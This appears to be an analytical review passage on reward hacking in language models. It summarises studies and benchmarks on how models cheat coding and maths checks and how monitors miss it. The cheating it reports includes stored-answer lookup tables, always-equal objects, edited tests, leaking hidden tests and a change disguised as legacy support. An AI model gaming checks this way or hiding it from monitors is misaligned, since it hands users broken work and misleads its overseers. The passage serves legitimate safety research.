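"Tuesday" appeared about once every five training steps at first, but after 100 steps it was in 47.7% of the stories and its share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no loophole is safe just because it is rare. That conclusion may be too strong, since even "Tuesday" appeared in about one story out of 600 at first, and a loophole in a complex system could be many thousands of times rarer.

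Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out how the delay depends on rarity. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematical problems and had another language model judge the answers. Some judges accepted certain symbols and stock phrases that solved nothing. For each one, the researchers calculated its exposure, the expected number of times it would earn reward in one training step:

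exposure = N · p · a

N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers that contain the phrase before training, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In those runs, the loophole it exploited first always had the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only half of them. A loophole the judge always accepts may therefore matter less than one it accepts half the time, if the model tries the second much more often.

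Exploitation took hold after the model had received between 234 and 804 rewards from a loophole. The delay was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. If a model needs 500 rewards, a loophole with an exposure of 5 takes hold after about 100 steps, and one with an exposure of 0.5 after about 1,000. The runs lasted 300 steps, and no loophole with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

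To get exposures that high, Lyu and colleagues had to add the phrases to the model's earlier training. Without this step, the total exposure would have been below 0.03, and at the same rate a loophole would need more than 16,000 steps to take hold. That is far more steps than they tested, but the estimate suggests how a loophole can seem absent in a short training run and appear in a longer one. Generating more answers per step would also shorten the delay, because it raises N.

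The difficulty of honest work mattered in training too. Before training with the judge, the model solved about 17% of one set of problems and 76% of another. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the model learned to exploit the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In the other five, it didn't learn to exploit the judge on either set.

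This result doesn't require the model to prefer less work. The training algorithm compared eight answers to each problem and reinforced a passing answer more strongly when fewer of the others passed. If a share q of the answers pass, the strength of this reinforcement is

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If only one of the eight answers passes and it is a cheat, the algorithm reinforces it with a strength of about 2.5. If six pass, the algorithm reinforces a cheat among them with a strength of only about 0.5. Fewer honest answers pass on harder problems, so the algorithm reinforces each successful cheat more strongly.

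However, making honest work easier isn't always safer. In Prime Intellect's runs with a more structured writing task, the secretly rewarded word took hold after 38 steps when the task was almost impossible and after 47 to 51 steps when it was trivial. It took longer, 58 and 77 steps, when the task was moderately difficult and the model could still improve.

The difference probably comes from how the two experiments combined rewards. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, cheating earned no more than a correct answer, so a model that could already solve a problem had nothing to gain by cheating. In Prime Intellect's experiment, using the word earned reward on top of the reward for the task, so once the model had mastered the task, it could earn more only by using the word.

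### When models are reluctant to cheat

Relative difficulty affects how often models cheat, but it doesn't determine their choice. In one task in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the honest route takes about eight tool calls. o3 found the answers in a nearby folder and finished in two calls, including the one that found the folder. If loopholes this easy were common in the benchmark, the margin was often below 1 even on standard tasks. Yet o3 worked honestly on about 88% of the standard tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on all of them.

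One likely reason is that companies train models not to cheat, which lowers hack rates without making any loophole harder. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text, but their hack rates on the standard tasks were 0.6% and 13.9%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. R1-Zero may have been better at finding loopholes, more likely to use the ones it found, or both.

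Instructions can change a model's behavior even when the difficulty of cheating and of honest work stays the same. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed the solutions and tests for 89 command-line tasks in a folder that agents could open. GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks when it had no warning. The rate fell to 15.9% with a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, and to zero when the instructions specifically ruled out solution and test files.

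The general warning, by contrast, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's hack rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the rate was still 16.3% under an explicit ban on reading the folder. Roth and colleagues also found that models cheated more on tasks that took them longer, but they didn't vary the length of any task, so something else about the longer tasks may have encouraged cheating.

In the text-based games, hack rates changed little when Roth and colleagues told models that their existence depended on winning, and Claude and Gemini cheated less. This is surprising because a model that weighs score against effort should cheat more when winning becomes more valuable. The models may not have believed the threat, or may have taken it as a sign that someone was testing them.

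A simple rule shows how reluctance can hide the margin. Suppose a model cheats only if this saves more than r tool calls:

I − L > r

Suppose r is 15 and the loophole takes 2 calls. If honest work takes 12 calls, cheating saves 10, which is less than r, so the model works honestly. If honest work takes 23 calls, cheating saves 21, which is more than r, so the model cheats. The loophole is easier in both cases, with margins of 2/12 (about 0.17) and 2/23 (about 0.09). A designer who saw no cheating on the shorter task might wrongly conclude that the loophole was harder than honest work.

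This also makes generations of models hard to compare. If a new model needs half as many calls for both routes, honest work on the longer task takes 11.5 calls and cheating takes 1. Cheating now saves only 10.5 calls, so the model works honestly again, although the margin hasn't changed. Better safety training could have the same effect by raising r, and could lower the hack rate even while loopholes became easier relative to honest work.

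To measure how the gap in difficulty between cheating and honest work changes, researchers would have to tell successive models to look for a loophole in some runs and to work honestly in others, then compare the effort, including failed attempts. They would also need versions of the models that were not trained against cheating, because that training might keep a model from searching for loopholes as hard as it could.

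## Rates of cheating across weaker and stronger coding agents

Most of the evidence on successive models is less direct. It comes from studies that give the same coding tasks to many models and count how often each one cheats. Some find less cheating in stronger models, and others find more.

### Smaller gaps and fewer hacks in stronger models

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 pieces of software from written specifications. The smallest was a program for reading data files, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest was the core of an operating system, which takes about 110,000. The agents could see a set of tests that each checked a single feature. A second set, which they never saw, combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while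 a hidden test asked for all three in one query. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the specification, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. The measure of reward hacking was

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In about 2,000 runs, both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between results on visible and hidden tests was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but even the strongest models still had one.

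If every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is close to 100% minus the score on the hidden tests. The trend then reflects little more than stronger models writing better software. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written each feature separately and failed to connect them. One database passed all the visible tests and only 35% of the hidden ones. That still counts as a loophole, because the tests pass and the user has no working database, but the agent didn't have to search for it. It got there because it couldn't combine the features it had written.

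Even a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under constant human supervision had a gap of 14.5 percentage points. It accepted many invalid programs, which the tests used during its development had never included.

One of the deliberate exploits also involved a compiler. The agent ran an existing compiler on the visible test programs, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program that managed the agent's attempts chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

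More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An earlier study by the same team, included in the appendix, measured this on two sets of tasks. In one set, where the goal was to speed up code for graphics chips, the share of tasks that improved on the public measure but not in realistic use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of search to 57.8% after 100. Some of the increase may come from tasks that had not improved in either way after 10 steps. Still, it seems that a better model finds the intended solution more often, while a longer search gives any model more chances to reach a loophole.

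*EvilGenie* uses 154 difficult problems from programming contests. Nine of them are ambiguous, which means that the tests reject some valid answers. On the other 145, three commercial agents rarely cheated:

| Agent | Correct, honest solutions | Copied answers or altered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 77.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1% | 2.1% |

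The cheating rates correspond to one, one and three problems, too few to rank the agents. Claude Code also submitted partial shortcuts on 20.7% of the problems, such as a program that solves small cases correctly but returns a fixed answer for large ones. The benchmark counts these separately from cheating because they may be honest attempts at problems the model can't solve.

The order was different on the nine ambiguous problems. Codex, the best solver, wrote expected answers into its program on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few to prove much, but the results suggest that a model can be good at solving problems honestly and still cheat when an honest answer won't pass.

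The benchmark also compares ten models in the same set-up. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems cheated less. Across all ten models, cheating showed no significant trend over time. Any such decline is partly arithmetic, because a model seldom cheats on a problem it has also solved. A model that solves 95% of a benchmark can cheat on only about 5% of it.

### More cheating in larger models and on impossible tasks

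*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* varied the size of the model and kept its training the same. The models practiced on about 3,200 programming problems, and a flawed test program supplied the reward. It had three weaknesses. One was that a program could return an object that claimed to be equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. An answer counted as a hack if it earned at least 80% of the points on the flawed tests and less than 10% on a complete set. At the end of training, the hack rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5 were:

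| Parameters | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% |
| 7 billion | 48% |
| 14 billion | 65% |

The paper describes this as a threshold, which resembles the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw in their traffic simulation. Testing three sizes isn't enough to show how sudden the change is or where it happens between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from two other families had hack rates close to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's, so the result isn't specific to Qwen.

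The smallest model may have hacked less because it rarely wrote an exploit by chance, which would have given the training algorithm little to reinforce. This explanation would fit the first premise of the case against hardness margins, that how hard a loophole is to find depends on the model searching for it. It wouldn't establish the second premise, because the larger models were presumably better at honest programming too.

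*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In one problem, the instructions imply that a function should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. The prompt tells the agent to follow the instructions when the two conflict and not to change the tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

ImpossibleBench altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in large existing programs, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which consists of short contest problems. Each task had one version with a single wrong test and another with two tests that contradict each other. Of the eight models tested, GPT-5 performed best on the original tasks. It cheated to pass 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% (three of 103) of the LiveCodeBench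 tasks with a wrong test.

On the SWE-bench tasks, more capable models generally cheated more. Among Anthropic's models, however, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as writing a program that counts how often a test has called it and changes its answer accordingly.

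This benchmark counts only cheats that work. A weak model that tries to cheat on the tests and fails gets the same cheating score as one that never tried, so some of the difference between models may be due to skill at cheating. *EvilGenie* adds that correcting a wrong test is arguably what a user would want, even though the instructions forbid it.

Most problems in *EvilGenie* have an honest solution, so a stronger coding agent has fewer occasions to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, even a stronger agent can raise its score only by cheating. The two benchmarks could therefore give different results even if they tested the same models under the same conditions.

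### Whether cheating moves to harder tasks

*EvilGenie* leaves open the possibility that cheating moves to harder tasks as models improve, rather than declining, which would reconcile some of these results. Suppose a model cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly. If it solves 40 out of 100, it cheats on 30. A stronger model with the same habit solves 90 and cheats on 5. On a harder set of 100 tasks, of which the stronger model can solve only 40, it cheats on 30. On a fixed benchmark, the cheating rate would fall from 30% to 5%, although the stronger model is just as likely to cheat on a task it can't solve honestly.

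This explanation requires models to cheat more on harder tasks, and several studies find that they do. All 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more on the hard versions of its tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, models rarely tried to cheat on easy problems, and more of them tended to try on harder ones. In *SpecBench*, the gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the software. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and larger programs also give an agent more parts to connect.

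*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of final submissions as reward hacking. Agents cheated less with larger datasets, possibly because more data makes the intended pattern easier to learn.

Two other results seem to suggest the opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original was easier. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models that could cheat, then tested them on two sets of programming problems. The models cheated less on the harder set, where the highest rate was 14%.

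Both results make sense if harder tasks also have harder loopholes. An agent may have to understand a large program before it can fool the tests, and a complicated program takes longer to understand. The impossible tasks also have no honest solution, so starting from an easier task doesn't make them easier to solve honestly. *Countdown-Code* likewise attributes its lower rates to hacks that were harder to carry out. Cheating should therefore shift toward harder tasks only where the extra difficulty affects the honest solution more than the loophole.

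The explanation also predicts that each new generation starts cheating at a higher task difficulty than the last. To test this, researchers would have to measure cheating at every difficulty level across several generations while keeping the loopholes equally hard. The studies above compare difficulty levels or generations, but don't show whether the difficulty at which cheating starts rises with each generation.

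### A capability estimate that depends on cheating

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on very long tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

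METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this choice had a huge effect on the estimated time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

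METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its tasks provide little evidence about such long horizons, because only 5 of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating also left no data for several of the long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. This is what one would expect if cheating had moved to harder work.

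Whether cheats count as failures or successes also affects any comparison between cheating and capability. For example, two equally capable models might each be able to complete 60 out of 100 tasks honestly. The first never cheats and scores 60. The second cheats on 30 of the tasks it could have completed honestly and on 20 that it couldn't. It scores 30 if cheats count as failures, which makes cheating look more common in weaker models, and 80 if they count as successes, which makes cheating look more common in stronger ones.

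A separate test of ability avoids this problem, but it has to measure the relevant ability. A model can do well on MMLU, the test *SpecBench* uses, without being good at building large programs or finding loopholes.

### What training, instructions and monitoring hide

Companies also train their models differently, which can affect cheating rates more than capability does. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. If a study's strongest models come mostly from a company that trains hard against cheating, capability will seem to reduce cheating. A study of models from different companies could find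 the opposite.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how much the type of training affects cheating. Two models received further reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in one version with ordinary tasks and in another with rewards for hacking. On the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, the first model cheated 0.5% of the time after ordinary training and 52% after training that rewarded hacking. The second model's rates were 6.4% and 13%. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, both models cheated less after ordinary training than before it, so more practice at coding doesn't have to produce more cheating.

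A model can also stop using a loophole without forgetting it. *Proxy Reward Internalization* copied its 14-billion-parameter model when about 40% of its answers were hacks, then trained the copy with the complete tests instead of the flawed ones until its hack rate fell to 3%. When shown earlier hacks, the copy could still recognize that the programs were wrong, predict that the flawed tests would accept them, and explain why, almost as often as before. After the flawed tests were restored, its hack rate returned to 25% within 22 training steps, compared with the 164 steps the original model had needed to reach that level.

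Instructions can also change how the models compare. With loosely worded instructions, both GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. When Zhong and colleagues told them to stop and report any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%. GPT-5 therefore shows a large improvement over o3 under the stricter instructions, but almost none under the loose ones.

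Recorded rates also leave out cheating that nobody notices. Zhong and colleagues used two language models as monitors to look for cheating in records of agents that had passed impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the short contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 made a change to satisfy an incorrect test but described it as support for older software, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

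If stronger models hide their cheating better, the recorded rate can fall while the real one rises. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of cheating would record a rate of 36% for a model that cheats 40% of the time. If a newer model cheats 50% of the time and the monitor catches only half of it, the recorded rate is 25%. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection.

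### Whether the skills behind loopholes improve faster

Comparing the underlying skills is useful because we can't tell from cheating rates whether exploiting loopholes gets easier faster than honest work does. One such skill is cybersecurity, since some loopholes require an agent to break into a computer system. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

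The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length, in human working time, of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete reliably. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months. Lyptus Research used METR's method with ten professional security experts and found somewhat slower growth, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares these figures with METR's earlier estimates for software and research tasks.

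| Type of task | Source of estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR | Since 2019 | 7 months |
| Software and research | METR | 2024 | Possibly 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Cybersecurity | Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

The table shows no evidence that cybersecurity skills have improved faster than general software skills. If each of the two costs had halved once per doubling time since 2019, the hardness margin would have grown by about 40% a year. But two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend. If the doubling time fell to 3 months for cybersecurity but stayed at 4 months for software,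 the margin would halve every year.

The estimates come from different tasks and different rules. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's figure of 4.7 months is for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time using at most 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. METR's threshold is 50%. The difference in threshold may not matter much, since AISI's November estimate was 8 months at both levels, but the token limit could hold back models that do well when given longer to work. AISI also describes its set of tasks as narrow. A difference of a month or two between the estimates could easily come from the choice of tasks.

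Cybersecurity skill is also only a rough proxy for skill at finding loopholes. An agent can edit a test file it has permission to change without knowing anything about security. The same improvement in programming can help it write legitimate software, break into a server and recognize a weak test.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on honest work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favor tasks with a clear result that a program can check, and that progress on real research is much slower. It cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Exploiting a loophole in an automated test also has a clear result, since the output either passes or fails. Agents may therefore be improving at exploiting loopholes as fast as benchmarks suggest,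 but more slowly at the messy work that designers want. That would support the second premise, although this inference combines two kinds of data that nobody collected to test it.

### Checks that see only the result

Training is another reason to expect trouble as models improve. A verifier, a program that checks final answers during training, rewards a correct answer equally whether the agent solved the problem or cheated. Developers can add a reward model or a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning to make the easiest loophole harder to find. But the combined check still makes mistakes, and training then favors outputs that exploit them.

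More computing power lets the model search further for mistakes in the check. To improve the check, people need information about what they would accept in unusual cases, and much of that has to come from human judgment. Training the monitor against the model would help the check keep up, but someone would still have to decide the doubtful cases. If the search keeps growing faster than the supply of these judgments, better checks will only delay the point at which loopholes become easier to find than intended solutions.

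The delay could still be long, because some current failures have simple causes. An agent with an impossible task and no way to report the problem can earn reward only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12% on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, with only a small loss of performance on the original tasks. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
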